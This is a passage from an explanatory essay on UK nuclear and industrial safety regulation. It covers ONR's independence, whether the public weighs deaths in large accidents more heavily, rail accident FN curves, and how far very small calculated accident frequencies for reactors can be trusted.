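Letting the government define tolerable risk is a problem because it also wants to build reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the UK has joined, requires states to separate the regulator's functions from those of bodies that promote nuclear energy. Fingleton recorded a concern that ONR would be less independent if it reported to a department that promotes nuclear technology, but made no recommendation on this. He still gave the task of defining tolerable risk to three departments, including the energy department, which promotes nuclear power, and the Ministry of Defence, which needs nuclear submarines and warheads.

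Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, researchers at the University of Sussex, have long argued that British governments support civil nuclear power partly to sustain the skills and suppliers that the submarine programme needs. If they are right, ministers may approve a risk to the public for military benefits that are left out of the case for a power station. The review is at least open about the military interest. It covers civil and defence sites together and asks the government to consider society's demand for nuclear energy, decommissioning and defence when defining tolerable risk.

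The UK government also plans to change ONR's legal purposes, and describes the change in two ways. In one passage, ONR would gain the ability to consider national security, climate and economic growth, which would let an inspector take account of the harm done by delay. In another, it would gain an objective to further the government's goals in those areas. This second version is much harder to reconcile with the treaty, because it would make ONR partly responsible for promoting the industry it regulates.

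ONR already answers to a separate implementation panel, chaired by Lord Vallance, for the pace of reform. According to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), the panel's members come from government, regulators, industry and the original Taskforce, and it reports to the Prime Minister's office. The government says it is not deregulating and will keep to international safety standards. ONR's chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, accepts part of the criticism, and told S&P Global that making regulation more proportionate would require "a mindset shift by regulators and industry".

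Ministers can set a tolerable frequency without deciding whether a particular plant meets it. They could publish the figure with the evidence and reasons for it, and leave ONR to judge each operator's estimate. ONR's independence matters most when it judges these estimates, because an operator or minister who wants a plant to go ahead has an interest in a low one.

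## Whether people do regard many deaths at once as worse

Most researchers who have surveyed the public since the early 1980s have found that people give a death in a large accident about the same weight as a death in a small one, or slightly less. HSE nevertheless wrote in 1992 as if the public's extra aversion to large accidents were an established fact, and ministers who set a strict figure for such accidents might justify it by saying that the public wants one. What railways spend on safety and what happens after a crash are weaker evidence because they depend on much besides the number of deaths.

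### British Rail's higher value for large accidents

Transport bodies decide how much to spend on safety by putting a value on preventing one death. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) explains how this works in the UK. If 100,000 people would pay an average of £20 each to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is the £2 million they would together pay to prevent one expected death.

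In 1994 British Rail adopted two values for preventing a death. Where people had a good deal of control over the risk, as with accidents on platforms that kill one person, it used the Department of Transport's figure for road deaths, £715,330 in 1992 prices. Where a risk affected many people who had little or no control, or where the risk was already high, it used £2 million. British Rail would therefore pay as much to prevent one death in a major train crash as the department would to prevent 2.8 deaths on the roads.

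British Rail based the higher value on expert opinion. David Ball, who later co-wrote the 1998 study behind HSE's chemical guidance, directed a study that asked people with long experience of such decisions how much extra weight six factors deserved. The factors included the potential for catastrophe, lack of control, dread and the blame that would fall on the industry. The £2 million reflects all six factors, so it does not show how much the experts would have added for the number of deaths alone.

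A fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, and about half of all deaths on the London Underground could be expected, over time, to occur in accidents that killed ten or more. In early 1994, London Underground asked passengers whether 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. The respondents, who used both the Underground and cars, discussed safety in 30 groups of six to eight and then answered individually. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports that 67% disagreed that the single accident was worse and 20% agreed.

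In their research review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) interpret the 67% who disagreed as thinking the separate accidents worse, but anyone who thought the two equally bad would also have disagreed. The next question, which was clearer, offered two schemes that would cost the same and prevent the same number of deaths over 25 years, one in large accidents and the other in small ones. Of the respondents, 46% chose the small-accident scheme, 23% chose the large-accident scheme, and 31% thought them equally good.

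People with a preference then said how many deaths the other scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. The average of their answers depends on how it is calculated. Suppose half of a group values A twice as highly as B and the other half values B twice as highly as A. The average ratio of A to B is then (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25, but the average ratio of B to A is also 1.25, so each option appears to be worth more than the other. The researchers later switched to a method that gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other a fraction, then takes the ratio of the average scores, which is exactly 1 in this example. In the Underground data, a death in a large accident was valued at 0.98 of a death in a small one under the original method and 0.79 under the newer one.

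Some of these answers may reflect doubts about whether large accidents can be prevented, rather than views about the deaths. In discussion, people doubted that money could do much to prevent such accidents, because they thought each had a unique and unpredictable cause. They were told to assume that both schemes would work equally well, but if they didn't believe this, the survey understates how much they minded large accidents.

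### Surveys before and after Ladbroke Grove

In another survey, commissioned by HSE and three government departments, researchers questioned 130 people in England and Wales in 1998. Only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. On average, people valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death.

In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London and killed 31 people. HSE commissioned a follow-up survey of 150 people in the London commuter area, with a quota of at least 40% regular train travellers. The share who would put rail first because of large accidents rose to 23%, but with samples this small the increase could easily be due to chance. The value placed on preventing a rail death rose to about the same as for a road death, and to 1.16 times as much among people who travelled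 at least 1,000 miles a year by train. The crash may not have caused the rise, because the second survey included more rail users and covered a different area.

In 2003 the Rail Safety and Standards Board, which advises the industry, dropped the higher value and adopted the roads figure for all rail accidents. Jones-Lee and Spackman attribute the change to these two surveys and to pressure, including in the House of Lords, to treat safety the same way on every form of transport.

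The board wanted to confirm the finding, and in 2006 it funded two much larger surveys. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, describe how one team of interviewers questioned people face to face while another survey ran online. The first had 1,033 respondents and the second 1,957. People chose between programmes that would each prevent ten deaths from different causes over ten years, and the researchers then varied the numbers until the two seemed equally good. The table gives some of the combined results:

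| Death prevented | Value relative to one responsible adult passenger killed in a train accident |
|---|---|
| Passenger in a large collision caused by signal failure | 1.18 |
| Passenger in a large accident with a fire in a tunnel | 1.11 |
| Passenger who trips and falls from a platform | 0.86 |
| Adult trespasser taking a short cut | 0.41 |
| Drunk passenger who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

In this survey, people did put a premium of 11% to 18% on preventing deaths in large accidents, though this was much smaller than the effect of the victim's own conduct. The research team lost faith in online surveys a year later, when over a fifth of 1,098 people rated an injury that healed within a week as worse than one that needed a night in hospital and took up to two weeks to heal. But the online format doesn't explain the premium, because the face-to-face survey in 2006 had given very similar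 results.

The board kept a single value for all deaths, but the ALARP test may still give some extra weight to large accidents. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, the rail regulator seems content with an older rule of thumb for cases in which each person's risk is low. Under that rule, an operator should spend up to one or two times the value of the benefit if an accident would have no wider social consequences, and up to three times if it would have some.

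Most of this British evidence comes from one group of researchers, and Jones-Lee, who helped lead it, also co-wrote the 2013 review. It is somewhat reassuring that their results do not all agree, but evidence from elsewhere would make the conclusion safer.

### Choices between gambles

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. By their count, 13 show people preferring the option with the greater spread of possible death tolls, three show people avoiding it, and three are mixed. The tally is a rough guide at best, because some of the studies hardly tested attitudes to large accidents.

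For example, Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin told 53 people in an experiment that a disease threatened 100 islanders and that serum was short. Giving everyone a small dose would leave each islander with a 10% chance of death. Giving larger doses to half of them would leave that half with a 5% chance and the rest with 15%. All but one of the 53 chose equal doses. The review counts this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable. But both options have ten expected deaths, and the standard deviation is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small for anyone to notice. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly.

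The wording of a question can reverse the result. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. With one programme, 400 will certainly die. With the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The expected toll is 400 either way. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% of people took the gamble, but when the same outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When James Druckman later asked the question in terms of both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain option. A regulator could therefore find public support for either attitude by changing the wording. Criterion lines are expressed in deaths, the wording that produces less aversion to the gamble, but that does not make it the fairer wording.

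Some results also fail to replicate. In 1982 Max Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let each of the 100 face a separate 1 in 100 chance of death. Both options have an expected toll of one, but the separate risks carry a 26% chance that two or more people die. Of the 118 people, 100 supported the sacrifice, which looks like strong aversion to multiple deaths. But when Keller and Sarin asked a version of the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks.

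Other researchers have estimated the exponent a in the formula N^a, which gives the weight of an accident that kills N people. In 2006, Marcus Abrahamsson and Henrik Johansson asked people to state the death toll that would make two gambles equally bad. They used each answer in the next pair of gambles, so the series of answers showed how much worse each larger toll seemed. Their questions went up to 1,000 deaths, and most people's answers implied an exponent below 1, which means that each death counted for less as the toll rose.

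In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) found no extra aversion to many deaths at once among lay people or hazard experts in two tasks involving between one and 100 deaths. In an experiment where people traded the frequency of road accidents against deaths per accident, he estimated an average exponent of 0.84, applied to the number of deaths. An accident that killed ten people would therefore count as much as about seven separate deaths.

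These estimates assume that people use the probabilities as stated. People often treat small probabilities as larger than they are, which would make rare, large accidents seem worse and raise the estimated exponent. The estimated exponents were low despite this.

Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues got a different result in a study of electricity generation, which matters more for Target 9 because it concerned nuclear power. They asked people what they would pay to reduce the risks from fossil fuels and from nuclear power, including nuclear accidents that would kill thousands. People responded to the number of deaths in a nuclear accident but not to its probability. Rheinberger and Treich count this as aversion and suggest that people dread nuclear accidents because such accidents are rare and beyond an individual's control, whereas drivers feel they have some control on the road. But people may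 have ignored the probabilities because they found such small numbers hard to use.

All of these choices were hypothetical. In experiments with real money, people pay more to insure against a loss that would hit them alone than against one that would also hit others. They seem to mind a shared loss less than a solitary one, though sharing a financial loss is very different from dying in the same accident.

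### What officials prefer

Public officials seem more averse to large accidents than the public is, though not consistently. Rheinberger and Treich describe a 1991 study in which Philippe Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French administrators to compare accidents that would kill ten, 100 and 1,000 people. Their answers implied a strong aversion to large accidents. But the administrators were responsible for local safety, and may have been thinking of the other constraints of their job. In Sweden, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues put the same questions about road safety to the public and to administrators. The public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that kill one person. About 40% of the administrators preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40% preferred to prevent small ones, and the rest had no preference.

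Officials have their own reasons to fear a large accident. Sir Bill Callaghan, in *Risk, Regulation and Rationality*, a lecture on his time as chair of the Health and Safety Commission, recalls that the Ladbroke Grove crash happened on his second day in the post. By the end of that week he had met the Prime Minister twice, visited the scene and chaired a live press conference. A single death on a railway platform does not place such demands on an official. An official who wants to avoid them, or the public inquiry that follows, will give large accidents extra weight whatever the public thinks.

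People in Rheinberger's research said that whoever plans safety should answer for repeated small accidents, but they put rare, large ones down to chance. Officials may therefore be wrong about what the public will blame them for. But people may be more forgiving of an imaginary crash than of a real one, since survivors and bereaved families pressed hard for an explanation and an apology after Southall and Ladbroke Grove.

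### Falling concern for each victim

Psychologists have found that concern for each victim tends to fall as the number of victims rises. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people about programmes that save lives. As the number of people at risk grew, respondents became largely insensitive to how many of them a programme would save. The researchers called this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way an extra candle is harder to notice in a bright room than in a dark one. If people respond to deaths in the same way, an accident that kills 1,000 will seem less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100.

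Rheinberger and Treich discuss several explanations. People may be unable to feel the loss of many strangers, whereas a single victim with a name and a face moves them. Helping may also seem less worthwhile when people know how many a programme will fail to save.

Numbing would explain exponents below 1, but it is a poor reason to set a line shallower than -1. People who react less to the thousandth death than to the first would probably not say, on reflection, that the thousandth victim mattered less. The surveys that found no aversion call for the same caution, because some people may have thought about large accidents and decided that they deserve no extra weight, while others may not have felt the difference between 30 deaths and one. The Underground survey is less likely to have this problem, because its groups discussed the question first and compared equal numbers of deaths.

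### What railways spend after a crash

Safety has in practice had a higher priority on British railways than on the roads. Jones-Lee and Spackman note that this difference can continue even though the same value for preventing a death is now used for both, because factors outside the cost-benefit calculation also influence decisions. Callaghan says that HSE insisted on higher standards after the rail crashes of his time, at a cost to the industry and the taxpayer. Critics replied that the money would have saved many more lives on the roads. About 3,400 people a year were dying on Britain's roads, so as many died there every three or four days as in the Ladbroke Grove collision.

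Callaghan thinks the critics have a point, but he does not consider the extra spending irrational. People accept more risk when they drive than when they take a train. That is a reason to spend more on preventing rail passengers' deaths of any kind, but it does not show an aversion to large accidents. A test for aversion would compare what the railway spends to prevent a death in a collision with what it spends to prevent a death on a platform, with the same degree of control in each case.

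Spending after a crash may also be a response to press coverage. The press covered the Ladbroke Grove crash heavily, but the survey HSE commissioned afterwards found almost no increase in support for putting rail first because of large accidents. If the railway spent more after the crash, the survey gives little reason to think that greater public aversion to many deaths at once was the cause.

### Whether large accidents cause more loss per death

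Large accidents could still deserve extra weight if the wider losses grew faster than the number of deaths. The rail crashes of Callaghan's time are a small test of this. In October 2000 a train derailed at Hatfield and killed four people. Railtrack, which owned the track, did not know enough about the track's condition to judge where trains could safely run at speed. It imposed speed restrictions that brought the whole network close to a standstill, and the company did not survive. The Ladbroke Grove crash had killed nearly eight times as many people without such disruption across the network.

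The public reaction did not depend only on the death toll either. After a derailment killed one person at Grayrigg in 2007, there were no calls for a public inquiry or retribution. Callaghan puts this down to a prompt apology from the chief executive of Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, which he contrasts with the silence and evasion of the companies involved in earlier crashes.

These few cases from one industry can't rule out a general tendency for larger accidents to cause more loss per death, but they do suggest that the cause of an accident and the response to it can matter more than the number of deaths. Drawing on earlier research, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued similarly in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that an accident's effect on society depends partly on what it signals about future trouble. They found too little justification for calculating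 that effect from any function of the number of deaths. Hatfield fits their argument well, since the broken rail there raised doubts about track all over the country.

Reactions to the Fukushima accident fit it too. Japan shut down all its reactors in the years after the accident, although radiation had killed very few people, if any. Even in China, people who lived near a nuclear plant came to see it as more dangerous and less acceptable.

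The response to an accident can also cause further deaths. When trains are slow and unreliable, some passengers drive instead, and driving is more dangerous. An analyst can add an estimate of these deaths to the toll, but the number depends on how many people change their travel plans, not on how many died in the crash. Using an exponent of 2 instead of 1 would not have made the losses after Hatfield any easier to predict.

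### How steep a line the evidence supports

The survey results can be turned into exponents and compared with criterion lines. The table assumes that the large accidents killed ten people in the 2006 surveys and about 27 in the Underground survey:

| Evidence or criterion | Exponent | Weight of each death in an accident that kills ten |
|---|---|---|
| Road accident experiment | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Underground survey, 1994 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
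| Line of slope -1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rail surveys, 2006, tunnel fire | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Rail surveys, 2006, collision | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Line of slope -2 | 2 | 10 |

At the highest of the survey exponents, an accident that kills ten times as many people would have to be about 12 times rarer, compared with ten times rarer at a slope of -1. Estimates of accident frequency are much too rough for a regulator to notice that difference. Even British Rail's figure of £2 million, which also allowed for dread and lack of control, gave each death only 2.8 times the usual weight. A line of slope -2 gives each death far more weight than that, even for an accident that kills ten.

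For ordinary industrial and transport accidents, public preference supports a slope close to -1, not -2. The evidence is weaker for nuclear accidents, where the study by Itaoka and colleagues suggests that people are averse to many deaths at once, and for accidents that kill more than about 1,000 people, which few of the surveys covered. A regulator that wants a steeper line for either kind of accident would have to show that wider losses rise faster than deaths, and by how much.

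## Whether such rare frequencies can be known

A criterion line is useful only if analysts can estimate how often a plant's accidents would happen. Target 9's boundaries are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, and no nuclear power station has run for even a century, so nobody can check a plant against them by counting its accidents. Analysts instead calculate the frequencies from models, and critics doubt that such small numbers are trustworthy.

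### What an accident-free record can show

Suppose accidents happen at random with a constant frequency of f per year. The chance of having none in T years is then e^(-fT). Statisticians commonly ask how high f could be before that chance falls below 5%:

e^(-fT) = 0.05, so f = 3.0/T

If T years pass without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident frequency is 3/T. Such a record is good evidence that the frequency is below 3/T, but does not by itself show that it is much lower.

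| Years without an accident | 95% upper bound on the frequency |
|---|---|
| 60 (one reactor's working life) | 1 in 20 pa |
| 2,000 | 1 in 670 pa |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 pa |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 pa |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million pa |

Confirming that a plant meets the BSL of Target 9 would therefore take about 300,000 accident-free years. Pooling the records of similar plants shortens this, but 400 reactors, roughly the world's total, would still need 750 years. A short record can't distinguish a plant that meets the target from one that misses it by a factor of 100, so it doesn't show that a plant is dangerous either.

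### The nuclear record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, fuel melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If Fukushima counts as one accident, that is one such accident in about 6,700 reactor-years.

Fewer of these accidents would count under Target 9. Three Mile Island released too little radioactive material to count. Chernobyl clearly counts, because the usual assumptions about small doses imply thousands of eventual cancer deaths. Fukushima also counts on those assumptions, because published estimates of the collective dose in Japan are well above the 2,000 person-sieverts that imply 100 deaths.

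Two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a frequency of 1 in 10,000 pa, ten times the BSL. If every reactor had an accident frequency of exactly 1 in 100,000 pa, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.2, with a less than 2% chance of two or more. This comparison favours the industry, because the BSL covers a whole site and many sites have several reactors. But if small doses are harmless and Fukushima does not count, there has been only one accident, and the chance of at least one at that frequency was 18%. The dispute over counting cancers from small doses therefore affects whether the world's record is consistent with the British target.

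The industry can object that these accidents are poor evidence about British plants, since Chernobyl's reactor had no Western-style containment building and a tsunami like the one at Fukushima is very unlikely on British coasts. These differences are fair reasons to expect a lower frequency in Britain, but weaker reasons to leave the accidents out of the record entirely. Almost any accident looks like a special case once engineers know its cause, and the next one may have a cause that nobody has yet considered.

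Britain's power reactors have run for fewer than 2,000 reactor-years without such an accident, so their record alone can't show that the frequency is below about 1 in 670 a year. Counts of power reactors exclude the 1957 fire at Windscale, in a reactor that made plutonium for weapons, which may have caused around a hundred cancer deaths by later estimates.

### Where accidents are common enough to count

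Railways have enough accidents for analysts to draw an FN curve from the record. HSE commissioned such curves for rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001, published as HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*. Andrew Evans, who co-wrote the 1997 critique of criterion lines, has since extended the railway data. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1967 to 2019, which killed 321 people. The average frequencies below follow from his counts:

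| Deaths, N or more | Accidents in 53 years | Average frequency (pa) | Frequency at the 2019 accident rate (pa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.34 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.094 | 0.011 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.057 | 0.006 |

Between 1 and 10 deaths, the curve has a slope of about -1.2. Between 10 and 30 deaths, it flattens to about -0.5, but that part is based on only five accidents.

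The last column is much lower because the railway has become safer. Evans estimates that fatal accidents per train-kilometre fell by 7.4% a year, which brings the expected number of fatal accidents down to 0.17 a year by 2019. He found no significant change in the average number of deaths per accident, so the column is based on the assumption that the mix of accident sizes stayed the same. In another paper, *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, Evans prefers long-term trends for rare events such as train accidents, and recent data for road accidents, which are far more common.

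Later accidents offer a small test of Evans's estimate. No fatal train accident of this kind happened between Grayrigg in 2007 and the end of 2019. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB)'s *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* then lists fatal accidents at Carmont in 2020 and Talerddig in 2024, so the 12 years without one had not shown that such accidents were over. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB)'s *Annual Report for 2025* describes how a train at Talerddig ran through the loop where it should have stopped and collided head-on with another. At Evans's rate, the expected number of accidents for 2020 to 2024 was 0.87, and the chance of two or more was about 22%, so the estimate held up reasonably well.

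Europe has more accidents to count. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) has summarised Evans's work on the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland from 1980 to 2019. The rate of fatal train collisions and derailments fell by 5.6% a year from 1990, and by 2019 about 3.9 were expected each year. A few years of new data can test that figure, but they are less useful for estimating how often the largest accidents happen. The Independent's *Spain train crash* reports that dozens of passengers died when two trains collided at Adamuz in January 2026.

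Even railway records are of little help in estimating the frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more people. No British accident in Evans's data killed that many, so the upper bound from 53 years is 3/53, or 1 in 18 a year. For a more precise estimate, an analyst has to extend the curve from smaller accidents. The 2019 rate implies an accident with ten or more deaths about once in 93 years, which becomes once in 930 years for 100 or more deaths if the slope is -1, and once in 9,300 years if it is -2. The choice of period also matters, because a collision at Harrow and Wealdstone killed 112 people in 1952, 15 years before Evans's data begin.

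The rail industry also has a Safety Risk Model, which estimates risk from the possible causes of accidents. Evans reports that its estimates of deaths a year have been consistently higher than his. The record since 1967 is too short to show whether the model is too pessimistic or allows for large accidents that happen not to have occurred in that time.

### Building a rare frequency from common ones

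Analysts of nuclear plants get below the limits of the record by breaking an accident into failures that happen often enough to measure. Suppose a reactor releases radioactive material only if it loses grid power for a long time, its main diesel generators fail and its backup generators fail too. The numbers here are invented:

- Long loss of grid power: 1 in 100 pa
- Main diesels fail when needed: 1 in 1,000
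- Backup diesels fail as well: 1 in 100

Multiplied together, these numbers give 1 in 10 million pa, the BSO of Target 9. Grid records and regular tests of the generators can support each number without millions of years of observation.

The multiplication assumes that nothing causes all three failures at once. If a flood that happens once in 10,000 years would cut the grid connection and disable both sets of generators, the true frequency of losing all three is about 1 in 10,000 pa, a thousand times higher than the calculated figure. Similarly, at Fukushima the earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami then disabled most of the generators. An analyst can add a flood to the model only if they have thought of it.

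### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

Another way to test such models is to have several teams analyse the same plant. A European exercise recorded in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, did this with an ammonia store to measure the uncertainties and find their sources. A second exercise, ASSURANCE, followed from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams, one of them from HSE, studied another ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, lorries and a pipeline.

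The teams visited the plant, worked from the same documents and agreed some common assumptions. Each then used its own methods. Six of them calculated frequencies, including those for a set of accidents that all the teams had agreed to assess:

| Accident | Lowest estimate (pa) | Highest estimate (pa) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 |
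| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 170 | 1,400 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 77,000 | 26 |

Some of the differences arose because teams used different failure databases, or took different numbers from the same one. Other differences came from how the teams described the plant. For one pipe, the assumed length ranged from 6 to 200 metres, and one team assumed it was in use for only five hours a year, while the rest assumed it was in use all year.

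The estimates of harm also varied. For a ruptured pressurised tank in unfavourable weather, the distance at which the gas could still kill ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres.

These differences affected the FN curves. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 pa, the number of people killed ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most cautious team. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out such differences, so the curves don't describe the real risk. All six teams put the plant above the Dutch line. The line through HSE's fifty-death point is higher, and whether the plant exceeds it could depend on which team does the analysis. That line's limit for 20 deaths is 1 in 2,000 pa, which is 50 times the frequency in the lowest estimate. Its limit for 2,000 deaths is 1 in 200,000 pa, half the frequency in the highest estimate.

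A regulator may not be able to tell from one team's error range how much other teams' estimates would differ. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

The teams agreed more closely on the order of the risks. Nearly all those that calculated frequencies picked the same accidents as the most likely, and all of them ranked a ruptured lorry tank as the least likely. The seventh team only counted the safeguards that would have to fail, without considering how reliable each one was, and put the ruptured lorry tank among the most likely accidents.

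Analysts may agree more closely now than they did in ASSURANCE twenty-five years ago. ASSURANCE also concerned a chemical store, whereas nuclear operators model their plants in far more detail. But more detail does not guarantee agreement, since many of the differences between analysts in ASSURANCE came from judgements about what to include. HSE's own estimates for Canvey also changed between its first report and its second.

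### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford argue that the chance of a mistake limits how far anyone should believe a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

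P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analyst calculates a frequency of 10^-7 pa for a reactor accident that kills 100 people. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly flawed, and if it is, the true frequency is 10^-3. The result is

10^-7 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 x 10^-6 pa

This is 11 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the analyst had calculated 10^-5, allowing for the same doubt would have raised the figure by only a tenth. The argument therefore weakens claims that a plant meets the BSO more than claims that it just meets the BSL.

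An error could also make a very small estimate too high, but only by a very small amount. An estimate of 10^-7 can be too high by at most 10^-7, but it can be too low by thousands of times as much.

Ord and colleagues give evidence that serious mistakes are more common than 1 in 1,000. They cite research estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

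Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One safety study had put the risk that a collider in New York State would destroy the Earth at less than 2 x 10^-9 per year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, found a gap in the reasoning. A legal study, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), applies the same argument to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva and suggests allowing for a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that its safety assessment is wrong.

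The risk can still be low even if the argument for it is flawed, though. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider argument, their estimate of the risk was even lower, below 10^-12 a year. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on P(X if not A), the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate.

For reactors, the accident record offers a rough value. Someone who distrusted a plant's model completely would still know that it was a power reactor, and such accidents have happened about once in 10,000 reactor-years. A flaw could still be worse than that, so the table also includes 10^-3. The calculated frequency is 10^-7 pa throughout:

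| Chance that the model is badly flawed | Overall frequency if the true figure is then 10^-4 | Overall frequency if it is then 10^-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 x 10^-7 pa | 1.1 x 10^-6 pa |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 x 10^-6 pa | 1.0 x 10^-5 pa |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 x 10^-5 pa | 1.0 x 10^-4 pa |

Every result is above the BSO, and only the last is clearly above the BSL. So a careful analysis can give reasonable grounds to think that a modern reactor meets the BSL, but hardly any analysis could justify confidence in a figure of 10^-7.

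Better evidence can reduce the doubt. Ord and colleagues recommend replicating the analysis independently, having a second team try to prove the first wrong, and adding arguments that don't rely on the same assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. ONR expects operators to examine a plant's design in more than one way, but those analyses are rarely independent. If the engineers who chose the height of a sea wall underestimated the largest wave, the same mistake may appear in every analysis.

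They also suggest checking a model's predictions for smaller, more common accidents. ONR could do some of this. It holds the models for every civil power reactor operating or under construction in Britain, according to its *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024). When a site reports an incident, ONR can enter the failures into the model and calculate how likely core damage was. It uses the results to direct its inspections, but could also use them to test the models. If the models predicted 0.002 core-damage accidents for a group of reactors over 20 years, but the chances of core damage calculated for the near misses in that time added up to 0.02, the models would probably be too optimistic. The test would miss any fault in how the model treats the remaining safeguards, because the same model calculates the chance that they would fail.

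### Ranking designs and finding weak points

Defenders of these models reply that an operator can learn a lot from a model without trusting its total. If every frequency in it is ten times too low, the largest contributor to the risk is still the largest. ONR tells inspectors to look at how much each contributor adds to the total. If accidents that begin with a loss of grid power make up 60% of it, for example, a more reliable supply may be the best improvement. ONR also describes a site that was changing how it operated as it neared the end of its life. The model showed that some of the fuel-handling cranes, which would now be used more, carried a relatively high risk, and the operator improved them.

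ASSURANCE supports this reply up to a point, since the teams that calculated frequencies largely agreed on the order of the risks. But an error that affects only one part of the model can change the order. ONR warns that some models cover a reactor only at full power, include little about floods and other external hazards, or leave out the effect of equipment being out of service for maintenance. Others are too pessimistic because they don't include repairs. A model without floods would rank the diesel generators wrongly even if its data on them were accurate.

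Comparing two plants is harder than ranking the risks within one. If the same team analyses both designs with the same data and assumptions, many of its errors will affect both equally. If different teams do the work, a tenfold difference in the results may be due more to the teams than to the designs. Shared conventions would make such comparisons fairer, and Target 9 makes most sense as a test of whether a plant, analysed under those conventions, does as well as a good plant should. The conventions can still be wrong, and then every plant's figure will be wrong in the same direction.

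The reply does not remove the need for absolute numbers either, because the ALARP test depends on them. Suppose a £1 million measure would prevent an accident that kills 1,000 people and has a calculated frequency of 1 in a million per year. Over 60 years it would prevent 0.06 expected deaths, worth £120,000 at £2 million each. If the operator must spend up to ten times the benefit, its limit is £1.2 million, so it has to adopt the measure. If the true frequency is ten times lower, the limit falls to £120,000 and the operator can refuse. The operator could use a ranking to decide which measure to consider first, but not to decide when it can stop adding measures.

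## Extending the criteria to catastrophes that kill millions or everyone

HSE and ONR set their figures for accidents at industrial sites, and even the Canvey estimate concerned 500 deaths. An asteroid impact or a pandemic could kill millions of people, and physicists have had to consider accidents that would kill everyone. Extending the regulators' lines to events this large gives frequencies far smaller than those that analysts already struggle to estimate for a single reactor.

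### Continuing the lines

The table extends four lines, two from HSE's fifty-death point and two from the BSL of Target 9. All frequencies are per year. Seventy million is roughly the population of the UK, and eight billion that of the world.

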